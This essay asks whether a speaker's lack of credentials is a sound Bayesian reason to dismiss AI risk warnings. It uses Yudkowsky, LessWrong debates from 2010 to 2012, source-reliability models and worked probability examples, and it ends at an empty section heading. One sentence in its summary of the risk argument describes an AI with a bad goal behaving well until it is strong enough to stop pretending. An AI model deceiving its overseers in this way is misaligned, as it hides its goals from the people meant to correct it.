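# Whether a speaker's lack of credentials is a good Bayesian reason to dismiss arguments about AI risk

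## The dispute and the probability needed to judge it

The AI risk claim is that advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Its proponents picture systems far more capable than any human that pursue imperfectly specified goals and, without any hatred of people, use up energy and materials that people need to live.

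Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, pressed the claim hardest in the 2000s. He is self-taught and did not attend high school or college. He founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, but later came to worry about the consequences of very capable AI. From 2005 the Institute worked mainly on that danger, and since 2013 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

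Some critics took Yudkowsky's lack of degrees and technical results as a reason to discount or reject his warnings. A few put the point in Bayesian terms, including one participant in a 2012 argument about genius on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started. A Bayesian treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability theory. Whether a Bayesian should dismiss the AI risk claim because of who made it depends on what "dismiss" means, which fact about the speaker is at issue, and the result of a probability calculation.

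### The argument and its audience

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) summarized the Institute's case, starting from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. An AI able to do AI research could improve AI designs, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Diminishing returns would work against this. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought the rate of improvement was hard to estimate but expected it to be high, because if software is the bottleneck, there may be a surplus of hardware to run many fast copies of the right program by the time someone writes it. Safety measures might then come too late. Such an AI would have a use for the planet's energy under a wide range of goals, and one with a bad goal could behave well until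 it was strong enough to stop pretending. Yudkowsky and colleagues had little confidence that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, but they could not rule it out.

Nobody in 2010 could check this by experiment, because no system of that kind existed. Readers had to follow the reasoning or take somebody's word, and those who did not trust themselves to follow it looked at who was talking. In a LessWrong post that year titled *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (SIAI was the Institute), one of them asked how an outsider could tell a well-founded theory from a merely consistent one. He could follow much of the argument but not judge it, and he saw no peer review or third-party examination. He also wondered why better-known people who had thought about related subjects, such as the novelist Vernor Vinge and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, did not seem nearly as worried.

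Muehlhauser (2012), then the Institute's executive director, also raised the subject in *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*, where he passed on a friend's explanation of why mathematicians kept their distance. Yudkowsky had claimed world-class mathematical ability but lacked technical publications, and the friend thought this made him hard for a mathematician to take seriously. Muehlhauser had asked for criticism and received a lot of it, including one commenter's advice that the Institute should above all produce new formal results in mathematics. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* also introduced Yudkowsky as someone "who never attended college".

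In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky argued that his lack of a PhD was mostly a pretext for rejecting his thesis about AI, since nobody raised it when he wrote about human rationality. He thought people rejected the thesis at once because it reminded them of science fiction or an end-of-the-world cult, then searched for a reason and settled on the missing degree. He may well be right about many of them, but the lack of a degree can be relevant evidence even if it didn't cause the rejection. The first commenter under the essay similarly replied that many factors can feed into one estimate, including whether a speaker has a PhD, whether people with PhDs have reviewed the claims, and what they concluded.

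### Three acts of dismissal

Someone who dismisses Yudkowsky's warnings may be giving his word little weight as evidence, declining to read his argument, or concluding that his claim is false. Because the claim is about the chance of catastrophe, concluding that it is false here means concluding that the chance is negligible.

To give a speaker's word little weight, a hearer needs a reason to think that the speaker's assertions on the subject don't follow the truth closely. Source reliability is the degree to which they do. If it is low, the hearer's belief stays roughly where it was before the speaker spoke, and that starting probability could be high or low.

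Whether someone is justified in declining to read an argument depends on how long it would take to read, how likely it is to change their mind, and how much that change would matter. A government adviser who thinks the claim is 5% likely to be true might have good reason to spend a week on the argument, while someone who thinks it is 50% likely might not if it wouldn't affect any decision they have to make.

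Concluding that the claim is false is the most demanding of the three. It takes either evidence against the claim, or a low starting probability and no good evidence for it. The speaker's lack of a degree is not obviously either of these.

People easily switch between these acts. The LessWrong reader of 2010 wanted to know what to believe, given that he could not assess the reasoning. Yudkowsky replied under the post mostly with things to read, including his debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might take off. He also said the reader had not read enough to expect to judge the matter from his own estimates. That is a fair answer to someone who has declined to read, but it is less helpful to someone asking how much to trust the Institute in the meantime. Yudkowsky added that suspending judgment is not a realistic policy. A Bayesian has to agree, because a person who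 has read nothing still has some probability for the claim, whether or not they write it down.

GiveWell (2010), a charity evaluator, wrote in a blog post that the risks and upsides of AI are enormous, and regretted that many people laugh off the discussion. Its next point was that the Institute did not look like a strong opportunity for donors. Refusing to fund an organization is therefore a further decision, which one can make while taking its message seriously.

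### Five facts about a speaker

"He has no credentials" often stands in for a longer list of complaints.

Credentials in the strict sense are formal signs of competence, such as degrees, posts and prizes. Accomplishments are technical results, software or inventions that other people have tested. The two tend to go together, but a self-taught programmer whose code runs on millions of machines has accomplishments without credentials, and plenty of people with doctorates never produce anything that others use. When Muehlhauser defended Yudkowsky's abilities, he cited an early work on designing friendly AI, a long series of essays on reasoning, and a very popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. A commenter replied that an outsider would see an 11-year-old document that its author now considered defunct, some blog posts, and a rewritten children's story. Both could be right, since the list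 is decent evidence of talent and energy but weak evidence of technical skill in AI. Hardly anything on it had faced a technical test.

Yudkowsky (2008) is harder to classify. It is a chapter on AI and global risk in an Oxford University Press volume, so academic editors thought it worth printing. Their decision was a mild endorsement, but not a test of whether the chapter was correct.

Endorsements are other people's expressions of agreement or trust. GiveWell (2011) published notes of a conversation in which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, quoted Moshe Looks as telling AI developers that they "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". Tallinn described Looks as Google's lead developer of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities). An endorsement is at most as reliable as the endorser is on the subject, and how the endorser reached that view also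 matters. According to the Institute's staff, Tallinn spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and found none. An endorsement made after such a search is stronger evidence than a famous name on a conference programme. Karnofsky (2011), who interviewed the staff for GiveWell, accepted much of the premise about risk while asking separately about endorsements and about achievements such as patents and publications.

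A speaker's track record is how his earlier predictions turned out. It measures source reliability more directly than anything else here, but it requires predictions whose outcomes are known. In 2010, the outcome of the AI risk claim's central prediction was still far off, so anyone who wanted a track record had to use forecasts about other things and hope that skill at those carried over.

The remaining consideration is motive, meaning what the speaker gains if people believe him. The Institute relied largely on donations. Its staff told Karnofsky that it had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post objected that "giving us money is the best thing you can do" is less credible when the people who would receive the money say it, even if it is true. People can also have a motive to deny the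 AI risk claim, since a researcher who builds AI systems for a living has something to lose if the public believes it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, one chance for and nine against. Write H for a hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then:

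P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The left side is the odds of the hypothesis after counting the evidence. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds before counting this evidence. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

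Suppose a commuter knows that her evening train is cancelled one day in ten, so her prior odds that it is cancelled tonight are 1 to 9. Outside the station, a passenger coming down the steps tells her that it is cancelled. Suppose a passenger would tell her this 50% of the time when the train is cancelled, and 2% of the time when it is running, because he misread the departure board. The likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 2, or 25. Multiplying the prior odds by 25 gives new odds of 25 to 9, a probability of about 74%.

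If the speaker is instead a taxi driver waiting for a fare, he would say "It's cancelled" 90% of the time when the train is cancelled, but also 45% of the time when it is running. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, so the odds of a cancellation become 2 to 9, and the commuter's probability is about 18%. The words and the prior are the same as before, so the result differs only because the change of speaker changed the likelihood ratio.

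A missing degree bears on the AI dispute in the same way. Yudkowsky's lack of a degree is about equally probable whether advanced AI is dangerous or harmless, so on its own it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the AI risk claim. But it can affect the likelihood ratio of his asserting that claim.

We can simply multiply the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence only if they are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one does not change the probability of the other. If two passengers read the board separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the commuter can multiply 25 by 25 and reach about 99%. If the second passenger only repeats what the first told him, his report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should stay at 74%.

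Critics who list a speaker's deficits one after another can easily count much of the same evidence twice. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of people who are reliable about AI lack a degree and 20% lack technical papers, while among unreliable people the figures are 30% and 60%. Each deficit then has a likelihood ratio of one third for the hypothesis that the speaker is reliable, and multiplying the two gives one ninth. But people without degrees seldom publish technical papers, whether or not they are reliable. If 80% of reliable people without a degree have no papers, against 95% of unreliable people without one, the missing papers add a ratio of only about 0.84 once the missing degree is known. The combined ratio is then about 0.28 rather than one ninth.

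### The ad hominem label

An ad hominem argument disputes a claim by citing facts about the person who makes it. Textbooks commonly list it as a fallacy, and they are right that it is deductively invalid. "His claim is false" does not follow from "the speaker has no degree", since people without degrees often make true claims.

Probability theory sets a weaker test: whether the fact changes how much the speaker's assertion should count. "You only say that because you want the fare" is about as pure an ad hominem as possible, and the commuter who takes it into account is right to end at 18% instead of 74%. A ban on such reasoning would also apply to Yudkowsky's supporters. In quoting Looks, Tallinn asks the listener to count facts about people in Yudkowsky's favour. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens by granting that it is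 reasonable to defer to people one respects on AI risk, especially before one has spent much time on the arguments. If that is right, a listener can also reasonably give less weight to the assertions of a speaker he does not respect.

The textbook warning is right that the driver's motive gave the commuter no reason to think the train was running. After hearing him, she still thought a cancellation slightly more likely than before. His remark would lower her estimate below the original 10% only if he said "cancelled" more often on days when the train runs than on days when it does not. Anyone who argues that Yudkowsky's missing degree makes him unreliable, and that the AI risk claim is therefore false, needs something equally strong or a low prior that came from somewhere else.

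## What credentials say about a bare assertion

Suppose a listener has only Yudkowsky's word that advanced AI has a substantial chance of ending in catastrophe. She has not read his reasons and could not check them if she did. His lack of a degree matters only if it changes how reliable she thinks he is.

### A model of one report

Bovens and Hartmann (2003) give a simple model of this situation in *Bayesian Epistemology*. The listener assigns a probability *r* to the speaker being reliable. A reliable speaker asserts the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable speaker asserts the claim with probability *a*, whether or not it is true.

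In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) acknowledge that real people don't form opinions by tossing coins, but they defend the coin-tossing model as a minimal picture of an unfamiliar source. A listener seldom knows how a mistaken speaker formed his opinion, and treating it as random represents her ignorance.

If the claim is true, a reliable speaker is certain to assert it and an unreliable one may happen to:

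P(assertion | claim true) = r + (1 − r)a

If the claim is false, only an unreliable speaker asserts it:

P(assertion | claim false) = (1 − r)a

Dividing the first line by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the assertion:

Likelihood ratio = 1 + r / ((1 − r)a)

Suppose a listener starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and a is 0.5, the default that Bovens and Hartmann use. For illustration, r is 0.8 for a qualified speaker, one with training and tested work in the field, and 0.1 for an unqualified one. The qualified speaker's assertion has a likelihood ratio of 1 + 0.8/0.1, or 9, so the odds become 9 to 19. If the listener doesn't know which kind of speaker she is hearing and thinks the two equally likely, she can use the average r of 0.45.

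| Speaker | r | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 0.8 | 9 | 32% |
| Unknown, at even odds | 0.45 | 2.6 | 12% |
| Unqualified | 0.1 | 1.2 | 6% |
| Pure guesser | 0 | 1 | 5% |

A listener who gives the claim a 5% probability should raise it to 12% when a stranger asserts it, then lower it to 6% if she learns that he is unqualified. A critic who says that a Bayesian should update on Yudkowsky's missing qualifications is therefore correct, but the listener's belief is still slightly higher than it was before she heard the claim.

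The 12% for the unknown speaker is much nearer to 6% than to 32% because the claim itself makes her doubt that he is qualified. Unqualified people assert improbable things more often, so hearing this one lowers her probability that he is qualified from 50% to 24%. Learning that he is unqualified would then lower her probability for the claim by six points, since she already thought he probably was, while learning that he is qualified would surprise her and raise it by twenty.

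A missing degree doesn't settle which kind of speaker he is, though the reasoning above assumes it does. In the earlier example with invented figures, a missing degree and missing papers together had a likelihood ratio of about 0.28 for a speaker being reliable. Starting from even odds, that gives a 22% chance that he is one of the better speakers. His r is then about 0.25, and the listener ends up with a probability just above 8%.

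The listener's prior matters more than the speaker's credentials. A listener who starts at 50% and hears the unqualified speaker ends at 55%, while one who starts at 5% and hears the qualified speaker ends at 32%. Two people who trust Yudkowsky equally can therefore still disagree widely about AI risk.

### How easily an unreliable speaker would say it

Arguments about credentials are mostly about r, but a can matter just as much. The two informants at the railway station differ almost entirely in a. The passenger's figures, 50% when the train is cancelled and 2% when it is running, give an r of 0.48 and an a of about 0.04. The taxi driver's figures, 90% and 45%, give an r of 0.45 and an a of about 0.82. The driver is about as likely as the passenger to be tracking the truth, but his assertion is weaker evidence because he would probably say "cancelled" even if he weren't.

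The Institute's dependence on donations likewise raises a for its staff.

The value of a also depends on how the listener came to hear the speaker. If she had picked one person at random and asked him about AI, a would be the chance that a single unreliable person makes this particular claim, which might be low. If she heard it because people pass alarming stories around, a is close to 1, because someone was going to reach her with one regardless. With a at 1, the unqualified speaker raises her probability from 5% to only 5.5%. This is probably the best argument for ignoring an outsider's bare assertion, since among millions of people with opinions, some will say almost anything.

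At the other extreme, if an unreliable person would make the claim only one time in twenty, hearing it from the same unqualified speaker raises her probability to about 15%, more than the unknown speaker in the table does.

The AI risk claim is hard to place between these. Machines that turn on their makers are a stock plot of science fiction, so anyone could have picked up the idea there. But someone who only wanted to sound alarming could have chosen many other catastrophes. Anyone who uses the model has to choose a value, and a critic who considers only the speaker's qualifications has not done so.

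### Falling below the prior

No choice of r and a takes the listener below 5%. The term r / ((1 − r)a) can shrink to zero but cannot become negative, so the likelihood ratio is never below 1. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* applies the same general approach to several sources at once and likewise finds that reports from randomizers leave confidence unchanged. The LessWrong post *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* argues informally that someone who answers true-or-false questions at random is still right half the time, and that faulty reasoning does not produce "antitrue" conclusions that others can negate to find the truth.

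To end below 5%, the listener has to think the speaker is wrong more often than chance. Bovens and Hartmann's basic model has no room for such a person, but it is easy to add one. Let w be the probability that the speaker is reliably wrong, so that he asserts the claim when it is false and denies it when it is true. The likelihood ratio becomes:

[r + (1 − r − w)a] / [w + (1 − r − w)a]

This is below 1 exactly when w is greater than r, meaning the listener thinks the speaker is more likely to get the matter systematically wrong than systematically right. With r at 0.1, w at 0.2 and a at 0.5, her belief falls from 5% to about 4%.

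Merdes and colleagues give the example of a measuring instrument with the ends of its scale swapped, so that it reads hot when it is cold. It is very informative to anyone who knows about the mistake. The same is true of a determined liar, who has to know the truth in order to avoid it, or a contrarian who takes up whatever view informed people reject, in a field where informed people are mostly right. Both have some access to the truth, whereas a lack of schooling suggests ignorance, and ignorant people guess. So a missing degree is a reason to lower r, but hardly a reason to raise w.

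A critic might do better to argue that Yudkowsky is a contrarian. The critic would have to show that Yudkowsky is usually wrong when he departs from informed opinion, and that he departs from it often enough for his endorsement of a view to count against it. A list of failed predictions would not be enough, because someone who predicts events that everyone else puts at 5% is an excellent source if half of them happen.

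*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* quotes an article in which Yudkowsky made a related argument about flying saucers. He wrote that many embarrassing people believe in flying saucers, but that this cannot be Bayesian evidence against aliens unless aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. In general, poor advocates are evidence against a claim only if the claim would have fewer of them if it were true.

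Someone could argue that AI meets that condition. If the danger were real, competent people would have taken over the subject by now and displaced the amateurs, so an amateur still leading the discussion is evidence against the danger. This argument has some merit, but its evidence is the silence of the competent people. That makes it the argument from missing experts, which would be just as strong if Yudkowsky had never written about AI.

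The listener will also struggle to discover from a speaker's assertions alone that he is reliably wrong. Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who received ten reports from one source and revised their belief and their trust after each report. Some used a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model, and others used a rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source can be anything from always right to always wrong. Both kinds of listener began with mild trust and no special knowledge of the hypothesis. On average they were hardly more accurate than a listener who never changed her trust, and neither kind learned to recognize a source that was consistently wrong. Because they began by trusting the source, they took its consistent reports as a sign that it was trustworthy.

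Olsson's listeners did better against such sources when Merdes and colleagues told them how often hypotheses of the kind in question were true, but they still made large errors. The simulations suggest that a listener cannot work out a speaker's reliability just by comparing his claims with her own beliefs. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem when nobody can check the source's relevant past predictions. The values of r in the table therefore have to come from outside the model.

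### What an implausible claim does to its source

The listener can still revise her opinion of the speaker after one assertion, and she should. Suppose she starts with r at 0.45. The probability that he is reliable, given that he has made a claim she thought 5% likely, is:

(0.05 × 0.45) / (0.05 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5) = 0.0225 / 0.2975

After hearing the assertion, the listener's probability that the speaker is reliable is about 8%. A reliable speaker would have made the assertion only if the claim were true, which the listener thought unlikely, while an unreliable one would have made it half the time. So the people who thought less of Yudkowsky because his claim sounded absurd to them were not unreasonable, given their priors.

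She goes wrong if she then uses her new estimate of his reliability to discount the claim. She now gives him only an 8% chance of being reliable, so she might decide that his word on AI is nearly worthless and recalculate with r at 0.08. The likelihood ratio then drops to about 1.16, and her belief in the claim drops from 12% to 5.8%.

That counts the low prior twice. She used it to lower her opinion of the speaker, then used that lower opinion to discount the same assertion, on top of starting from a 5% prior. The 8% chance that he is reliable already takes the assertion into account. If he is reliable, the claim is true, since a reliable speaker asserts only true claims. If he is guessing, a 92% chance, the claim is still 5% likely. The total is again 12% (0.076 + 0.924 × 0.05, using the unrounded figures).

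Merdes and colleagues describe a similar error in listeners who hear several reports on the same hypothesis and use the speaker's revised reliability as a fresh starting point for each new report. The truth of the claim and the speaker's reliability are independent before the first report but linked after it, because the speaker is more likely to be reliable if the claim is true. A listener who still treats them as independent gives later reports the wrong weight, and her final belief can depend on the order in which she heard them.

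The 5.8% answer would be correct if the speaker had made another claim, on an unrelated subject, that she also considered 5% likely. The two claims together would lower her probability that he is reliable to under 1%, and her belief in either claim would be 5.8%. Someone who counts the low prior twice is in effect treating the speaker as if he had made two improbable claims instead of one.

The philosopher Lydia McGrew found the same structure in a debate about miracles. Robert Fogelin had imagined a man called Henry who tells one story after another about meeting celebrities, and used the example to argue that a low prior alone can make testimony unbelievable. In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, McGrew argues that Henry loses his credibility because he tells several stories about events that would have happened independently of each other.

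Critics of Yudkowsky could fairly treat an implausible claim on one subject as a reason to doubt him on another, within limits. Many listeners are surprised by the claims that an AI could improve itself quickly and that it would have little regard for people, but these are related parts of one account of the future. His claim to world-class mathematical ability is a better example because it has little to do with whether AI is dangerous. A listener who finds that claim implausible has some reason to trust him less about AI, though Yudkowsky could misjudge his own talents and still be a good judge of AI.

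A graduate student in mathematics reported something like this on LessWrong. Most of the smart people he had met who knew of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible, and the student thought their reaction to some of the claims had tarnished the rest. He believed they were now less inclined to think about threats to humanity's survival than before they heard of Yudkowsky. This is one person's impression of his acquaintances. If the student was right, and if their belief in the risk fell along with their interest, it fell further than distrust alone can explain in the model. Distrust could return their belief to where it started, but it would fall below that only if they thought Yudkowsky was reliably wrong.

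An improbable claim doesn't always discredit its source, either. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, points out that a witness who reports the result of a fair lottery loses no credibility, even though any particular result is very unlikely. With a million tickets, someone making up a result would name the winning ticket only one time in a million, so in the model *a* is as low as the prior. The listener's confidence in the witness stays at 45%, and her belief that this ticket won rises from one in a million to about 45%.

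An improbable claim discredits a speaker only to the extent that unreliable people would be likely to make it anyway. A listener might start with a 5% prior for the AI risk claim and put the speaker's reliability at 45%. If unreliable people would make the claim only 5% of the time, hearing it would leave her estimate of the speaker's reliability at 45% and raise her belief in the claim to about 48%. If they would make it half the time, her belief would rise to only 12%.

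McGrew adds that independent witnesses can "give back" credibility that one of them lost. Suppose another speaker with an r of 0.45 independently reaches the same view. The listener's belief rises from 12% to 27%, and the probability that the first speaker is reliable recovers from 8% to 17%. A third independent speaker raises these figures to 49% and 30%. Supporters who took the idea from Yudkowsky's essays don't count as independent witnesses unless they checked it for themselves.

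### The genius argument of May 2012

In May 2012, people on LessWrong argued about Yudkowsky's qualifications in the comments under a long critique of the Institute. One participant had summed up the critics' view as being that a high school dropout who had not yet created an AI had to be completely wrong. A critic called this a straw man and said that a Bayesian should nonetheless update on such facts. His argument went like this:

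1. Yudkowsky dropped out of high school and, in his early thirties, had no impressive technical accomplishments.
2. Someone of that age with neither schooling nor accomplishments is very unlikely to be a world-class genius.
3. It takes a world-class genius to form a valid opinion on AI risk.
4. So his opinion is probably worthless.

Another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky had skipped school rather than dropped out, and thought this was more common among "geniuses". The difference matters to a Bayesian because dropping out and never starting have different causes, and so may have different likelihood ratios. The critic replied that very few people are too clever for high school and every university, while many more miss out because they are less able or have a family to feed. He added that successful self-education is uncommon.

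He was surely right that the prior dominates here. Suppose one person in a million is a world-class genius. Even if skipping school were a hundred times as common among geniuses as among everyone else, someone who skipped it would have only about a one in ten thousand chance of being a genius.

On accomplishments, the critic argued that technical talent needs years of practice with feedback, so a gifted person would have tested work to show by the age of thirty. He said geniuses also know that others will ask for such work, and generally produce it if they want to be taken seriously. A defender pointed to the nonprofit, a blog with 8.5 million views, some work on decision theory and a very successful piece of fiction, and said that merely smart people usually fail at such things. The critic answered that people without technical talent also succeed at fundraising and popular writing. He added,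 correctly, that knowing someone has no technical accomplishments is very different from not knowing whether he has any. This is the difference between the unqualified and the unknown speaker in the table.

Yudkowsky was probably not a world-class genius, but the same is true of nearly everyone with a doctorate in computer science, including most professors. A degree raises the odds of genius, but from such a low base that they remain very low. His lack of a degree therefore adds little to the case for dismissing his opinion, which depends almost entirely on the premise that only a genius can have a valid one.

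The critic supported that premise by claiming that most world-class geniuses had formed no opinion on AI risk. Another participant replied that forming one could then hardly require genius. If most geniuses have never considered a question, their lack of an opinion is little evidence of how difficult it is. The critic changed his wording to a *valid* opinion and added that the risk, if real, threatened every genius with death, and that geniuses are presumably good at keeping themselves alive. The reply was that no physical law makes threats obvious in proportion to how lethal they are, least of all unprecedented ones.

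Someone's silence counts against a claim only if they would probably have spoken up if it were true. A brilliant number theorist who has never thought about AI would be silent whether or not the claim was true, so his silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

If only a world-class genius can judge AI risk, then the critic's own view that the warnings are mistaken is worthless too, and so are the reassurances of nearly all AI researchers, which leaves everyone with whatever prior they had.

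Suppose we grant the premise anyway, and give Yudkowsky one chance in a thousand of being reliable on the subject. With a at 0.5, the likelihood ratio of his assertion is 1.002, and a listener who started at 5% ends at 5.01%. His opinion is then worthless as evidence, as the critic concluded. But the critic also wrote that the evidence shifts estimates toward "completely wrong or not even wrong". This is true in one sense, because a listener who had put the claim at 12% on a stranger's word would go back down to 5% on learning that the stranger knows nothing. But if "wrong" means that AI is safe, the argument gives her no more reason to believe that than she had before she heard him.

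The participant who had talked about lethal threats said the critic would have a stronger, though not very original, argument if he compared Yudkowsky with AI researchers instead of geniuses. That argument is stronger because it is far more plausible that a sound opinion about AI takes knowledge of AI than that it takes genius, and a listener can check whether somebody has the knowledge. The missing degree and papers also become relevant, because they are much better evidence about training than about genius.

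The strength of the repaired argument depends on how much training improves a person's judgement of this question. If a trained researcher has an r of 0.8, the listener goes to 32% on the researcher's word and 6% on Yudkowsky's. If the researcher's r is only 0.2, she goes to about 7% on the researcher's word, one point higher than on Yudkowsky's. An r of 0.2 is not absurd, because in 2012 nobody had worked with a system of the kind Yudkowsky was worried about. A researcher who knew a great deal about training classifiers may have known little more than an attentive outsider about what a machine much cleverer than people would do.

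Later in the thread, the critic made a different objection: that Yudkowsky was badly calibrated, meaning that his confidence did not match how often he was right. The critic thought this explained Yudkowsky's confidence in a sudden AI take-off, and that the same beliefs held with appropriate confidence would be only mildly odd. This objection is more modest and more useful. A listener who accepts it should not adopt Yudkowsky's probability, but she can keep her own.

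One defender rejected the whole approach, arguing that for a Bayesian, a piece of writing is sufficient evidence of its own quality, so someone who has read it has little need for facts about the author. In probability theory, the writing is said to screen off the credentials, meaning that they become irrelevant once the reader knows the argument. The critic replied that this holds only if the reader doesn't have to take anything in the writing on faith, which is true of mathematical proofs but almost nothing else.

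## How much credentials matter once the argument has been read

Yudkowsky had made the defender's point himself five years earlier, in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). In his example, a man called Arthur hears surprising claims about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Neither gives reasons, and Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. Arthur then hears surprising claims about physics from David and Ernie, who each give the best explanation they can. David's explanation is detailed and has references, while Ernie's relies on several leaps of faith, and Arthur again assigns 90% to the first claim and 10% to the second.

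Arthur then learns that Barry and Charles present equally good technical cases, with references that check out, and that David and Ernie have the same credentials. If Arthur can follow the arguments, he should still believe David much more readily than Ernie, but Barry now has at most a small advantage over Charles. People can learn a lot from an argument even when they already know who is speaking, but the speaker's identity adds little once they fully know the argument.

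### The graph

Yudkowsky explained the difference with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it is running the pavement is slippery with probability 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore give a slippery pavement 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should give it 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. He drew this as a chain of causes, and drew argument and authority as a second chain:

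Night → Sprinkler → Slippery pavement

Truth → Argument quality → Expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts who meet those arguments tend to accept them. An expert's belief is evidence for a claim because it is evidence that good arguments exist. A reader who already knows how good the arguments are has no use for this indirect sign:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

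Expert belief is the last link in the chain, and a speaker's credentials, though different, work in a similar way. They matter because they indicate how good the speaker's reasons probably are, so a reader who has examined the reasons needs the credentials less.

Yudkowsky didn't think the equality holds exactly in practice. A good authority is more likely to know of any evidence against the claim, and a reader can't allow for evidence that the speaker never mentioned. Arguments are also hard to reduce to pure mathematics, so judging a step may take intuitions that come only from decades of experience. For example, he said that if he and the physicist E. T. Jaynes made the same statement about Bayesian probability, people should believe Jaynes slightly more, since fifty more years of experience must count for something. He thought this advantage was small and that a stronger argument could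 easily overcome it, and mentioned that he had found an error in one of Jaynes's books. All of this assumes a reader who can follow the argument, since someone who can't follow it can't use it to judge the claim.

These limits matter for the AI risk claim because a reader in 2010 could follow the reasons for expecting an AI to improve itself quickly but had no calculation to check.

### What a real reader sees

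The equality requires the reader to know the quality of the argument, but she has only an impression of it. "Argument quality" is also ambiguous. As a commenter noticed when the essay first appeared, it can mean the quality of the reasons that convinced the expert or of the version the expert passes on. Another commenter wrote that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them.

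A small model, again with invented figures, shows how much this matters. Suppose the argument for a claim is good 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A reader who gives the claim a 5% probability and then learns for certain that the argument is good should raise that probability to 32%, and no expert's opinion of the argument should then change it. Now suppose she judges arguments correctly only 80% of the time. If this one seems good to her, she should raise her probability to 13%. If an expert who judges arguments correctly 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to hers, has read it and also thinks it good, she should raise it to 28%. If the expert thinks it bad, she should lower it to 2.7%, below her original 5%.

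A reader can find an argument convincing and still be right to become less confident in its conclusion if a better judge has read it and rejected it. A critic of AI risk arguments can therefore cite unimpressed experts, but only those who have read the argument, since an expert who dismissed it on hearing the author's name did not judge its quality.

To calculate the effect of the speaker's own credentials separately, suppose a reader who gives the AI risk claim a 5% probability asks two people, one qualified and one not, to make the best case for it. Because she asked them to argue for the claim, their doing so is not evidence that it is true. How much she should update depends on whether she finds the case convincing and how often she would find such a case convincing if the claim were false.

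| Reader | Speaker | Convincing if true | Convincing if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | Qualified | 60% | 6% | 10 | 34% |
| Able | Unqualified | 40% | 5% | 8 | 30% |
| Novice | Qualified | 80% | 20% | 4 | 17% |
| Novice | Unqualified | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 7% |

A skilled reader catches most mistakes herself, so she gains little from knowing that the speaker would have caught them too. But a novice catches few, so she depends on the speaker to notice and admit the flaws in his argument, which an unqualified speaker often can't do.

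The speaker's qualifications raise the able reader's probability by four percentage points and the novice's by ten. The reader's own ability matters more. An able reader who has heard the unqualified speaker ends at 30%, while a novice who has heard the qualified one ends at 17%. Someone deciding how far to trust a convincing case for AI risk should therefore consider first how good she is at spotting errors in this kind of argument, and only then Yudkowsky's education. In 2010, probably nobody was quite as good at spotting such errors as the able reader.

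### Arguments with gaps

The critic in the 2012 genius argument objected that screening off works only when the reader takes nothing on faith. Other LessWrong readers made the complaint more specific that year. One had been trying to write about Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson on how suddenly AI might take off. He said he "still ended up with very little" even after filling the gaps in Yudkowsky's arguments with his best guesses. Another, who was summarizing the debate, had an outline that had already reached 28 pages.

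A critic replied that when an argument has gaps, the reader has to decide whether the speaker has good reasons he didn't state. If the speaker has very impressive accomplishments, the reader can suppose that he does, although this is still only a weak argument from authority. Otherwise, the simplest explanation is that the speaker left out nothing important. The critic concluded that authority can easily overrule an argument with gaps.

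This is a good objection, and it gets stronger as the gaps multiply. Suppose an argument has four steps that the reader can't check, and she thinks each has a 90% chance of being sound if a qualified person wrote it and a 60% chance if an unqualified person did. The chance that all four are sound is then 66% in the first case and 13% in the second. A moderate difference in trust at each step becomes a fivefold difference over the whole argument. (The figure for each step has to assume that the earlier ones are sound, because an author who got three hard steps right is more likely to get the fourth.)

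But if one of the steps fails, that defeats this argument without giving the reader a reason to think AI is safe. Other people can also fill the gaps. Once someone has written out a missing step in enough detail for the reader to check, the original author's credentials no longer matter. So the objection is a reason to distrust a sketchy argument from an unqualified author only until a more careful version appears, which the reader can judge by its content.

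### Readers whom any argument convinces

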